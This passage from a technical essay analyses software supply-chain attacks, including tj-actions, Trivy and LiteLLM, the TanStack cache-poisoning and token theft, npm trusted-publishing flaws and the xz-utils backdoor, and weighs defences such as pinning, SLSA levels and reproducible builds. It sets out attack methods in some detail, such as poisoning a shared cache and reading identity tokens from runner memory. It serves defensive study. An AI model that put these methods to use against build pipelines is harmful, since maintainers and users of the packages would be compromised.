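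Pipelines usually refer to an action by a version tag, and anyone with write access to the action's repository can move the tag. In March 2025 an attacker moved all the tags of the changed-files action to one malicious commit. Pipelines that used any of those tags then ran the attacker's code, although nothing had changed in their own repositories.

Unit 42 traced the attack back to a workflow of SpotBugs, a program that finds errors in code. The attacker stole a token there, used it to get into reviewdog, a code-review tool, and altered one of reviewdog's actions. That action ran in the changed-files pipeline, where it exposed a token with write access to that project's repository.

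The malicious code read secrets from the build machine's memory and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists cloud access keys, tokens for publishing packages and private RSA keys among the secrets at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* reports that 218 repositories were affected, about 1% of those that used the action.

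Unit 42 believes the attacker originally wanted to reach Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Less than two hours before the wider attack, the attacker obtained a token with write access to one of Coinbase's open-source projects, but did not manage to publish any packages with it.

### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

A year later, attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner that companies run in their pipelines to find known security flaws in images and other software. In late February 2026, they exploited a misconfigured workflow in the Trivy project and stole a privileged access token, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, the company that maintains the scanner. The team replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets.

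On 19 March the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in GitHub pipelines, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. The altered trivy-action first searched the machine for credentials, then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

The attackers also released a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4, through the project's own pipeline. GitHub's security advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) explains how. The attackers pushed a commit in which the step that normally fetches Trivy's source code downloaded malicious files from a lookalike web address. They tagged the commit as version 0.69.4, which started the release pipeline. The malicious files never appeared on the project's main branch.

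Like SUNSPOT, this attack changed the source on the build machine. Trivy's pipeline used a temporary machine, much as SolarWinds' newer system does, but this didn't help because the attackers' instructions arrived with the build job. An independent rebuild from the tagged source would have been clean. The advisory reports that Homebrew, which compiles Trivy from source for its users, was unaffected for this reason. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026), an early outside analysis, had counted Homebrew's copies among the infected ones.

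The release pipeline gave the attackers access to both a signing key and a signing identity. BoostSecurity found that the tampered step had access to a conventional signing key and its passphrase, along with passwords for several image registries. As of 1 April, Aqua Security had not confirmed that signing keys were stolen. Trivy also signs with Sigstore, and Trivy's *Signature Verification* tells users to expect a certificate in the name of the release workflow at the tag of the version they downloaded. The attackers could push a tag and start that workflow, so they may not have needed a key. GitHub's advisory lists a signature among the malicious 0.69.4 images but does not state whether it was valid. Its instructions for verifying the older version 0.69.2 include checking that the signing took place before the attack, apparently because the maintainers no longer considered the right identity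 sufficient.

Five days later, the attack reached LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to access AI models. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a version. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) by Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, the pipeline's steps shared one environment that contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. They believe a compromised Trivy read those passwords. *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of vulnerable and malicious packages, also attributes the compromise to the Trivy scan.

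On 24 March somebody uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. They were online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A company that built an image with the newest LiteLLM during that time would have packaged the malicious code, and its pipeline would have signed the image as usual. LiteLLM's official image was unaffected because its build recipe specifies exact package versions.

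LiteLLM has since started signing its images so that users can detect any that an attacker uploads with a stolen registry password. It signs every release with the same key, so this protection depends on keeping the key away from the scanner and other outside tools.

### Controlling the tools

These attackers mostly replaced the code behind a familiar name. A team can prevent this by referring to each tool by its digest, or to a GitHub action by its full commit hash. A pipeline pinned to a commit from before the attack keeps running the old code even if attackers move the tags.

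But an action pinned to a commit may still call other actions by tag. Pipelines that had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 9 April 2025 ran a harmless trivy-action, which could still fetch the malicious setup-trivy. Every tool in the chain therefore needs to be pinned to a digest, including anything a tool downloads while it runs.

A fixed digest also doesn't help if the code behind it is already malicious. The attackers' change to Trivy's release workflow referred to its malicious step by full commit hash, which looks like good practice. Unit 42 explains that on GitHub, a commit in a fork can be reachable through the original repository's address. A reviewer must therefore check that the hash belongs to the project's own history. Aqua Security warns against relying on GitHub's "Immutable" label instead, because it also appeared next to the malicious tags.

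Running builds without network access is another protection. The team downloads and checks all the inputs beforehand, and the platform blocks outside connections while the build runs. This would have stopped Trivy's pipeline from fetching the malicious source, as long as the block was not set in the workflow file, which the attackers had edited. Even then, the attackers could have put the malicious files in the commit itself.

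Some tools, such as Codecov's uploader, need network access to work. A list of permitted addresses would have blocked the Codecov theft, because the data went to an unfamiliar server. But such a list might not have stopped the malicious Trivy code. If that code could not reach the attackers' server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there.

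Keeping secrets away from outside code altogether is therefore safer, but it usually requires separate machines. The malicious versions of changed-files and trivy-action both searched the memory of the program that runs the pipeline, where GitHub keeps a job's secrets. On GitHub's own Linux machines, any step can obtain administrator rights without a password, so a scanner can still reach a secret that the team gives only to the next step of the same job. LiteLLM is dividing its pipeline into four isolated environments, with one for each of two kinds of tests, one for security scans and one for publishing.

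Even a tool without access to secrets can falsify its output. The team can limit the damage from a coverage tool or a scanner by giving it a copy of the code and keeping only its report. The report may still be false, so a signed record that a compromised scanner found nothing wrong is no evidence that the code is safe. A compiler is harder to contain because the next step signs its output. An independent rebuild with a different copy of the compiler can check that output.

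Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions of packages, to give others time to discover problems. The times for which the malicious versions were available suggest how much a delay could achieve:

| Altered tool or package | Time online |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | about 40 minutes |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | about 3 hours |
| setup-trivy | about 4 hours |
| trivy-action | about 12 hours |
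| Codecov's Bash Uploader | 108 windows over two months |

A one-week delay would have kept out everything in the table except perhaps Codecov's script. Aqua Security's commercial product similarly takes in new Trivy code late and after a security review, and it never received version 0.69.4.

But the week has to start when the content changes. The moved tags belonged to versions that had been public for months or years, and the attackers copied the original authors, messages and dates onto their malicious commits. A program that judged age by those dates would have accepted the new code at once. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions. And waiting works only if somebody finds the malicious code in the meantime. Customers had the SolarWinds backdoor for more than eight months before FireEye exposed it.

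## TanStack: malicious packages with genuine build records

The attackers who released a malicious version of Trivy had first stolen a token that let them push code to the project. On 11 May 2026, an attacker with no such access to TanStack published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages through the project's own release pipeline. TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications, which developers install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Kurmi (2026), a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, reported that the affected packages were downloaded millions of times a week. The malicious versions carried validly signed provenance attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

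Tanner Linsley of TanStack published a detailed post-mortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. According to the post-mortem, the attacker first ran code with the repository's privileges, then poisoned a cache that the release pipeline used, and then took the pipeline's identity token from memory.

TanStack used npm's trusted publishing, so its pipeline held no long-lived npm password to steal. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains how this works. A maintainer registers one GitHub repository and one workflow file with npm as the package's publisher. Each run of that workflow can obtain a signed identity token from GitHub, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential valid for only a few minutes. Sigstore accepts the same kind of token when it issues a certificate for signing the provenance attestation. An attacker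 therefore needed to run code inside the release workflow to publish a TanStack package with genuine provenance.

### A stranger's code on the project's build machine

On 10 May the attacker made a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and renamed it so that searches through TanStack's forks would miss it. The next morning the attacker opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes from one copy into another. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one.

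GitHub usually waits for a maintainer's approval before running workflows on a newcomer's pull request. Nobody approved the attacker's pull request to TanStack, so the main test workflow never ran. But a second workflow, which measured how a change would affect the size of the compiled library, used the pull_request_target trigger. GitHub starts workflows with this trigger without approval and runs them in the context of the project's own repository. That is fine for adding labels or comments to a pull request, but TanStack's workflow also fetched and built the proposed code, so the attacker's program ran on the project's build machine.

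This crossed the boundary between code that anyone may propose and the project's own build environment, but it did not yet let the attacker publish anything. The workflow's author had expected untrusted code, had meant the job that built it to have read-only permissions, and had used a separate job to post comments.

### The poisoned cache

Building a JavaScript project involves downloading many outside packages. To save time, a GitHub workflow can cache them for later runs. The read-only permissions did not cover this cache, because GitHub's caching tool saves files with a separate internal token. Workflows with the pull_request_target trigger also shared their cache with workflows on the main branch, including the one that released TanStack's packages.

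A workflow finds a cache entry by its label. TanStack's label contained a digest of the lock file, which lists the exact package versions the project uses. The lock file is public, so the attacker could work out which label the release workflow would look for. The digest covered only the lock file, so a matching label did not show that the cached files were the ones listed there.

At 11:29 UTC the size-measuring workflow saved 1.1 gigabytes of packages under that label, including the attacker's additions. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch. A maintainer who looked at the pull request that afternoon would have seen no changes in it.

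Once the cache entry was in place, the attacker's files could pass from an unreviewed build into a release build. When Linsley published the post-mortem, he already knew about the saved entry, including its time and label, but still wanted to confirm from the job logs that the workflow's setup step had called the caching tool.

### The identity token

Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated bug fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's programs along with its normal build tools.

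The release workflow had permission to request identity tokens, which trusted publishing requires, and any program that got into the workflow could use that permission. The malicious program searched the memory of the process that runs the job, found the token and used it to upload packages directly to npm. Linsley recognised the technique from the tj-actions attack of March 2025. The attacker had copied the script, including a comment crediting its source.

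The attacker used access to the release build to gain write access to the npm registry. The token passed npm's check because it did come from TanStack's release workflow on the main branch.

Linsley thinks the attack needed all three weaknesses. Without the cache, the attacker's program would have stayed in a job that could not publish. Besides poisoning the cache, the attacker needed a way to publish packages, and reading a token from memory required already running code on the machine.

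### Two failed runs and an outside alarm

The release workflow was meant to publish only if its tests passed. The attacker's changes broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its publish step, but the malicious program uploaded the first packages itself at 19:20:39. The run ended eight seconds later, and GitHub recorded it as a failure.

By then a maintainer had merged another change, and a second run had restored the same cache. Its packages reached npm at 19:26:14, and six seconds later this run failed too. Each of the 42 packages now had two malicious versions.

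TanStack received no alert of its own. About half an hour after the first upload, an outside researcher known as carlini posted a technical analysis on the project's issue page. The analysis described the malicious entry in the packages' dependency lists, so it relied on their contents rather than their provenance. The security company Socket phoned Linsley soon after the post to confirm the attack. The post-mortem credits carlini in its timeline but Kurmi in its summary, and Kurmi attributes the detection to StepSecurity's automated package analyst.

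Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the attacker broke the tests. Otherwise, the normal publish step would have produced cleaner-looking packages, and the attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Installing an affected version also ran its malicious program, which collected cloud, GitHub, npm and SSH credentials, looked up other packages the victim maintained, and published infected versions of them. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, Socket places the attack in a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which began on 29 April, and suspects a group named TeamPCP. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, some from the AI company Mistral. OpenAI re-signed all its applications with new certificates, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*.

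The maintainers could remove almost none of the packages themselves, because npm does not let a project remove a package that others depend on. TanStack marked the 84 versions as deprecated and asked npm's security team to delete the files, which took hours longer.

### Level 2 or Level 3?

Kurmi wrote that the malicious packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations", and several other reports repeated the description. SLSA's maintainers objected. The Build Levels grade how well a build platform protects builds and the records it makes about them:

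| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists, but it may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates the record and signs it | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

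At SLSA Level 1, anyone can easily forge the build record. At Level 2, forgery requires a deliberate attack, though according to SLSA the attack may be easy. At Level 3, the attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the build platform, which is beyond the abilities of most adversaries.

SLSA's maintainers place npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. It prevents a stranger who uploads an impostor package from producing a record that names the real project's repository, but a Level 2 platform does not have to stop one build from affecting another.

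The specification lists five isolation requirements for Level 3, and according to SLSA the TanStack attack violated three:

- A build must not be able to insert false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- A build must not be able to persist into, or influence, the environment of a later build.

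The other two requirements cover builds that run at the same time, and services through which outsiders could influence a build.

SLSA's maintainers have a reason to defend their framework, but the specification supports them on this point. Level 3 requires a platform to keep anything that authenticates the provenance out of reach of the build steps, but the malicious program read the token from the memory of the machine that ran those steps. Kurmi was right about the signatures but mistaken about the platform.

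The mistake is easy to make because a valid signature does not show which level a builder has reached, so whoever checks the attestation has to know the level in advance. A company that required Level 3 would have rejected the 84 malicious versions, but also TanStack's legitimate releases and every other package that relied on npm's built-in provenance. Developers can reach Level 3 on GitHub by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing their own, though SLSA acknowledges that this shifts trust to whoever controls the shared workflow.

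### How much Level 3 would have helped

SLSA argues that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route. The protection would have come mainly from cache isolation, which would have kept the attacker's files in the size-measuring job and left the release workflow with clean packages. Nobody has tested this by repeating the attack on a Level 3 platform, but it follows fairly directly from the isolation requirement.

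Keeping the signing identity away from the build steps would have helped less. It would have stopped the two uploads on 11 May, because the malicious program could not have obtained a token and the workflow had skipped its own publish step. But if the tests had passed while the attacker's files were still in the cache, the workflow would have published whatever the altered tools produced, and the platform would have signed an accurate record of the build. SLSA's specification allows the build steps to supply the digest of their output even at Level 3, so malicious code inside the build could substitute a different file and the platform would record that file's digest.

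SLSA's maintainers concede that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no rule about the resulting attestation can make up for it. This is consistent with their claim about TanStack but limits that claim to one route of attack. Level 3 blocks only influences that are not specified as part of the build, so it does not block a malicious package listed in the lock file or a malicious commit in the repository.

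SLSA also does not judge whether a workflow's trigger is safe, so it does not cover the weakness that first let the attacker run code. Two months later, attackers used the same weakness against AsyncAPI, an open-source project with tools for describing software interfaces. According to Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026), they ran code from a pull request, stole the access token of the project's automated account, and pushed commits to branches that publish automatically. The release workflows then built those commits and produced packages with valid provenance. The attackers did not need to poison a cache, and a Level 3 platform would have built their commits too.

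### Why the expected-builder rule would have passed

A careful company specifies what an attestation must contain. For TanStack, it might require a GitHub-hosted builder, the TanStack/router repository, the release.yml workflow and the main branch. The malicious packages met all four requirements, so even a correctly written rule would have accepted them.

A source attestation would probably have passed as well, because the commits that started both runs were ordinary changes that a maintainer had merged.

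The expected-builder rule is more useful against attackers who steal publishing credentials. In August 2026, attackers published malicious versions of keyv, cacheable and related npm packages, which together had about 515 million downloads a week. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026) describes two phases. The first malicious versions came from the project's own pipeline, after a commit to the main branch, and had valid provenance. The attack then spread to other maintainers' packages, mostly through stolen npm tokens and without provenance. Endor Labs counted 1,136 malicious versions across 384 packages. A company that required provenance would have avoided much of the second phase but accepted the malicious versions from the first, which included the most popular packages.

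### Monitoring the runs

Both malicious TanStack runs ended in failure, and a failed run should not publish anything. SLSA therefore suggests an alert for any package that comes from a failed run. Standard tools for verifying provenance do not check whether the run succeeded.

Such an alert could have gone off at 19:20:47, when the first run ended. That was eight seconds after the first upload, five and a half minutes before the second, and about 29 minutes before carlini's report. A person might not have reacted in time to stop the second upload, but an automatic response that suspended publishing could have prevented half of the malicious versions.

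SLSA's maintainers think an alert could have shortened users' exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, because outsiders raised the alarm within half an hour, and much of the later delay came from npm's rule against removing packages. Companies that install packages could gain more from the same information by waiting for a run to finish and accepting its packages only if it succeeded. This check would have rejected all 84 versions.

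This works only against attackers who make the run fail, and it depends on records that an attacker may be able to delete. In November 2026 an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to plant a secret-stealing program in tens of thousands of repositories, and it ran in more than 1,800 of them. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attacker reverted the change within a minute and then deleted the workflow run and its logs, often leaving only a skipped number in the run history. The program also forged passing results for the checks that protect a branch. A team should therefore copy run records to a separate system as they appear and treat a missing run as suspicious.

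Linsley pointed out that once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can obtain a token to publish packages, and nobody reviews the individual release. He proposed either a manual review of each release or a check that detects uploads from an unexpected step of the workflow. The check would have caught the uploads of 11 May, since the publish step never ran, but it would have missed a more careful attacker who altered the package and let the normal step publish it. A reviewer might have caught that, but only by examining the finished package, because the source code contained nothing unusual.

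Programs can do some of this examination. TeamPCP made the Mini Shai-Hulud code public the day after the TanStack attack, and Unit 42 studied Miasma, malware derived from that code. In one Miasma package, a file of about 200 kilobytes had grown to 4.29 megabytes, and Unit 42 considers such an increase a reliable warning sign. Checking for it works for Miasma but could miss smaller changes, such as the single line of malicious code in a 99-kilobyte file used in a September 2026 attack.

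### GitHub's changes in June 2026

After the TanStack attack, GitHub changed its tool for fetching source code into a workflow. The version released on 18 June 2026 does not, by default, fetch code from a fork in workflows that use the pull_request_target trigger, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates actions/checkout to Block Common Pwn Request Attack Patterns* (2026). This blocks the most common forms of the mistake in TanStack's size-measuring workflow.

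Eight days later GitHub restricted the cache. Until then, every workflow received a token that could read and write it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a workflow now gets only read access if it uses the default branch's cache and someone who is not a collaborator on the repository can trigger it. TanStack's size-measuring workflow met both conditions. If the attacker tried this today, the job would log a warning and finish without saving the poisoned files.

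Workflows triggered by a code push or a schedule can still write to the shared cache. An attacker who can push code, or who gets one of these workflows to install a malicious package, could plant files there for a later release. GitHub has closed the route from an outsider's pull request, but SLSA requires that no build can poison another build's cache, even within one project. Even with the two changes, a malicious build step can also reach the identity token.

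### The right name on the wrong repository

In the TanStack attack, npm identified the workflow correctly. In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security described a flaw in trusted publishing that made npm accept the wrong repository.

npm had recorded each trusted repository by name, in the form owner/repository. If the maintainer later renamed, moved or deleted it, the old name could become free. An attacker could then create a repository under that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and publish new versions of the package without stealing any credential. GitHub gives every repository and owner a permanent number that survives renaming, and it includes these numbers in the identity token, but npm did not check them.

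Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month, and carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. According to Zorz, a version published this way also has a valid provenance attestation, which names the attacker's repository. A company could spot the difference if it knew the project's new address, but if it still expected the old one and compared only names, they would match.

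On 2 October, GitHub, which owns npm, announced that unused trusted-publishing settings now expire after 48 hours and that the first successful publication ties a setting to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether this also covers settings used before the change. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

### Attackers who start the pipeline themselves

An attacker who can push code to a repository, or who holds its pipeline's credentials, may not need to exploit a flaw in GitHub or npm. On 9 September 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of dforge-mcp, a small npm package. The attacker changed three lines so that every push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish without supervision. The malicious version had valid provenance and remained the latest version for about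 36 minutes.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, which recommends an alert for any change to the conditions that start a release workflow. In this case, an alert would have given the maintainers up to 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish. Requiring a second person to approve such changes would be a better safeguard, provided the stolen account could not switch the requirement off.

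Two months later, attackers used the release automation of Ethersphere, which makes software for the decentralized storage network Swarm. They published malicious versions of bee-js, a JavaScript library, and Swarm Desktop, an application for running a Swarm node on a personal computer. One maintainer blamed stolen CI credentials, while Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) refers to compromised maintainer accounts.

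The library had valid provenance, and the Mac application was signed and notarised, meaning Apple's automated checks had accepted it. Both releases contained code to steal the key to the user's Swarm wallet and install a backdoor.

The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that the malicious library was the latest version on npm for about 75 minutes and that the malicious application stayed on GitHub for about eight and a half hours. The application's updater could offer the malicious version to Windows computers and newer Macs within about ten minutes of its release, so waiting a day before accepting updates would have protected those users. Few people seem to have installed either one. Socket estimated about ten downloads of the library, and the application had 65 downloads by the next morning, some of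 them by researchers.

TanStack's maintainers had to remove the poisoned files and close the route through which the files had entered, but had no stolen long-lived key to replace. Ethersphere's maintainers obtained a new Apple signing certificate and used it to sign version 0.56.3 of Swarm Desktop. That version contains the same code as 0.56.1, the last version before the attack.

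## xz-utils: a backdoor signed by its own maintainer

The attackers who released malicious versions of dforge-mcp and bee-js used stolen accounts or credentials, but the xz-utils attacker didn't have to steal anything. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project until its founder made them a maintainer, who could decide what went into the software and publish its releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases that contained a backdoor, both signed with Jia Tan's own key.

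xz-utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing files. It includes liblzma, a library that other programs load to read and write compressed data. Package installers and the Linux kernel use the format, so the software is present on a large share of Linux systems.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had developed xz-utils since 2005, with some help and without pay. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox, a researcher at Google, pieced together what happened from public emails and commits.

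Jia Tan's first patch, sent on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. The second fixed a problem with reproducible builds. Cox thinks the early patches look harmless even in hindsight. A November 2021 change to another project, libarchive, is more suspicious because it replaced a text-printing function with a less safe one. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an early academic analysis, leaves open whether this change had anything to do with xz.

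In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was ignoring Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's patches. Another account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow, mentioned long-term mental health issues and pointed out that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

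The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases. Cox thinks the attacker probably invented these people to push Collin into sharing control. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, also says three identities pressed for the handover: Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens. The evidence is circumstantial, but an innocent explanation seems unlikely.

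By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could commit to the repository without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Jia Tan made their first release, 5.4.2, in March 2023. The backdoor came almost 14 months after the first direct commits, so a year's probation for new maintainers would probably not have exposed the attacker.

Other projects relied on Collin's decision. Google accepted Jia Tan as a contact for xz in OSS-Fuzz, its service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to find errors. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that let liblzma choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The backdoor later depended on this feature. In July Jia Tan asked Google to switch the feature off in OSS-Fuzz's tests, citing a technical conflict that may have been real. A bot labelled the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact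 with a history of contributions to xz, and Google soon accepted the change.

### Two parts in two places

Most Linux users get xz from a distribution such as Debian or Fedora, which compiles thousands of open-source programs and supplies them as packages. Distributions often build each package from a release archive, a compressed file of source code that the project publishes for each version. An archive can contain files that are not in the project's repository, and the attacker exploited this.

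The repository contained the backdoor, disguised as test files. A compression library needs sample files, including damaged ones, to test how it handles errors. According to project notes written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of these files were made by hand, so they had no readable source. Jia Tan added a few more. As Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), they contained compiled malicious code and a script for installing it, compressed and scrambled.

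The other part was a build script, build-to-host.m4, which appeared only in the release archives. Funk (2024) showed on a security mailing list that it was a modified copy of a standard file from Gnulib, a shared collection of code for GNU software. When a distribution compiled xz, the script extracted the hidden material from the test files, which did nothing on their own, and added it to liblzma.

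The script acted only on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux machines with the GNU compiler, and only during the build of a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the format Fedora uses). An investigator who compiled the same archive by hand would have got a clean library.

The target was sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on most Linux servers. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. sshd does not use liblzma directly, but systemd's library loaded it, so the backdoor ran inside sshd. There it replaced a function that checks login keys. If a client presented a certificate made with the attacker's secret key, the replacement ran a command contained in that certificate, with full administrator rights and before any login. Other users could still log in, but it took longer.

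The attacker had little time to get this code into the major distributions:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Jia Tan adds the disguised test files |
| 24 February | Jia Tan publishes 5.6.0 |
| 26 February | Debian adds it to "unstable", its development version |
| 29 February | A developer proposes that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically |
| 5 March | systemd accepts the change; 5.6.0 reaches Debian's testing version |
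| 9 March | Jia Tan publishes 5.6.1 |
| 27 March | Debian updates to 5.6.1 |
| 28 March | Andres Freund, a software developer, privately reports the backdoor |
| 29 March | Freund makes it public |

Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to get the new version into Fedora 40. Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to update to 5.6.1, and other accounts with no history supported the request.

### The checks that passed

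Suppose that a careful Debian developer had run every ordinary check on the archive of 5.6.0.

The maintainer's signature was valid. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's page about the incident, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both malicious archives. Persson wrote on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's package had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023. He saw two possible explanations, both equally consistent with the signature: the attacker had prepared for a long time, or somebody had stolen an honest developer's key and accounts.

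Comparing checksums would not have helped either, because Debian's copy was identical to the file on the project's download page. Nobody could have recorded a clean digest earlier, as the OVHcloud customer did, because the xz archive contained the backdoor from the day it was released.

A Debian developer also signs a short file listing the digests of everything in the source package, including the original archive. That signature was valid too, since the developer had honestly packaged the archive the project published.

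An independent rebuild from that archive would also have passed, because both builders would have run the altered script and produced the same backdoored library. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) reports that xz was bit-for-bit reproducible in all 17 tested snapshots of a Linux distribution's basic packages. A second builder that didn't follow the Debian or RPM packaging process would have produced a clean library, but engineers expect some differences between such builds and might have attributed the mismatch to the setup.

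A provenance attestation for the Debian package would have named Debian's builder and the project's official archive. That record would have been accurate.

### A verified name

Short-lived Sigstore certificates would not have changed the result, because they would have named accounts that Jia Tan controlled.

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* suggests that projects verify a contributor's legal identity before making them a maintainer. Debian already does something similar for its own developers. Existing members sign a newcomer's key after meeting the person and checking an identity document. Verifying legal identity would have been a real obstacle for Jia Tan, who may have been several people, and it would have made prosecution easier.

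However, an attacker can steal an identity, or bribe or blackmail somebody with a genuine one. The paper also points out that publishing the names of people who maintain privacy tools may expose them to reprisals. A passport shows who somebody is, but not what they plan to do with their access. Even if Jia Tan had used a real name, the signatures on 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 would have been no better evidence that the code was safe.

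Once people knew that Jia Tan was malicious, the signatures became more useful. *PSA*, a discussion on a forum for Julia programming language users, recommended a patched copy of version 5.2.5 without Jia Tan's commits, and its author had checked the source against Collin's key. Julia's default version was then 5.4.6, which Jia Tan had signed but which had no known flaw.

The signer is only a rough guide to whose work a version contains, though. Collin built 5.4.1 himself in January 2023, after merging Jia Tan's patches for almost a year. A team that wants to avoid an author's work entirely has to check the commits too.

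### Comparing the archive with the repository

Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the altered build script, which was only in the archive. Jia Tan had added the script's name to the list of files Git ignores, which kept it from being committed by accident.

But legitimate archives also differ from their repositories. Many projects written in C use Autoconf, which generates a script that adapts the build to each machine. Maintainers include the generated files in the archive so that others can compile the program without installing Autoconf. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian packaging practices?* (Kekalainen, 2025) lists the differences for the clean version 5.8.1. Its archive added a configuration script of 26,434 lines, a change history of 17,392 lines and dozens of other files, including a legitimate build-to-host.m4.

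A reviewer of 5.6.0 would therefore have had to pick out the malicious file from many harmless ones. Kekalainen, a Debian developer, concludes that a diligent colleague could not reasonably have noticed it. Files of this kind are hard to read even when they are harmless. The one visible clue was the version number in the first line, which was 30 instead of the standard copy's 3.

That seems right for a person reading the archive, but a program could perhaps do better. Funk compared the file with the Gnulib original on the night of the disclosure and spotted the additions immediately, but Funk already knew which file to examine. A program could store the digest of every published version of these standard files and flag any copy that matched none of them. It would raise false alarms because some projects adapt the files for good reasons, but reviewers would have far less to read.

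Malka proposes comparing the compiled results instead. The distribution builds xz once from the release archive and once from the repository, and harmless differences between the sources should disappear during compilation. Malka tried this with xz 5.6.1 on the Linux distribution NixOS and got two identical libraries, because the backdoor was dormant there. After Malka set a variable that made the build look like an RPM build, the library from the repository was 210 kilobytes and the one from the archive was 258 kilobytes.

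NixOS would therefore not have detected the attack by this method, as Malka acknowledges. Debian or Fedora could have caught it, because their normal builds activated the malicious script. The method also requires packages that build reproducibly.

A distribution can avoid the archive by building from the repository, as Arch Linux began doing for xz on 28 March 2024. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on, and only 10 used the source archive that the hosting platform generates automatically from the repository. NixOS normally prefers such archives but could not use one for xz, because it needs xz to build the tools that process the repository version.

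Projects can also make the release archive reproducible, so that anyone can generate it from the repository and compare digests. The PostgreSQL database does this. The comparison then gives a clear yes or no instead of a long list of differences. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* argues that people could then spend their auditing time on the source code. But each project has to do the work, and a malicious maintainer has no reason to do it.

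None of these methods would have flagged the disguised test files, because the copies in the archive and the repository were the same. Collin's project has kept them in the repository's history, since they are harmless without the missing script.

### Would a public commit have helped?

Vincent Bernat wrote on a Debian mailing list on 1 April 2024 that he thought switching distributions to building from the repository would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker could have put the altered script there too. Someone replying in the thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024) was unsure how much the switch would have helped, but suggested that more developers now build and test from the repository than from archives. If the script had been in the repository, more people would have run the malicious build before the release.

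Five days later, the same disagreement came up on the Reproducible Builds project's mailing list, in a discussion of a new security tool. A developer known as kpcyrd wanted Debian to stop accepting files generated by Autoconf as source code. A future attacker like Jia Tan would then have to commit the backdoor to the repository, where everyone could see it, which kpcyrd considered "a win".

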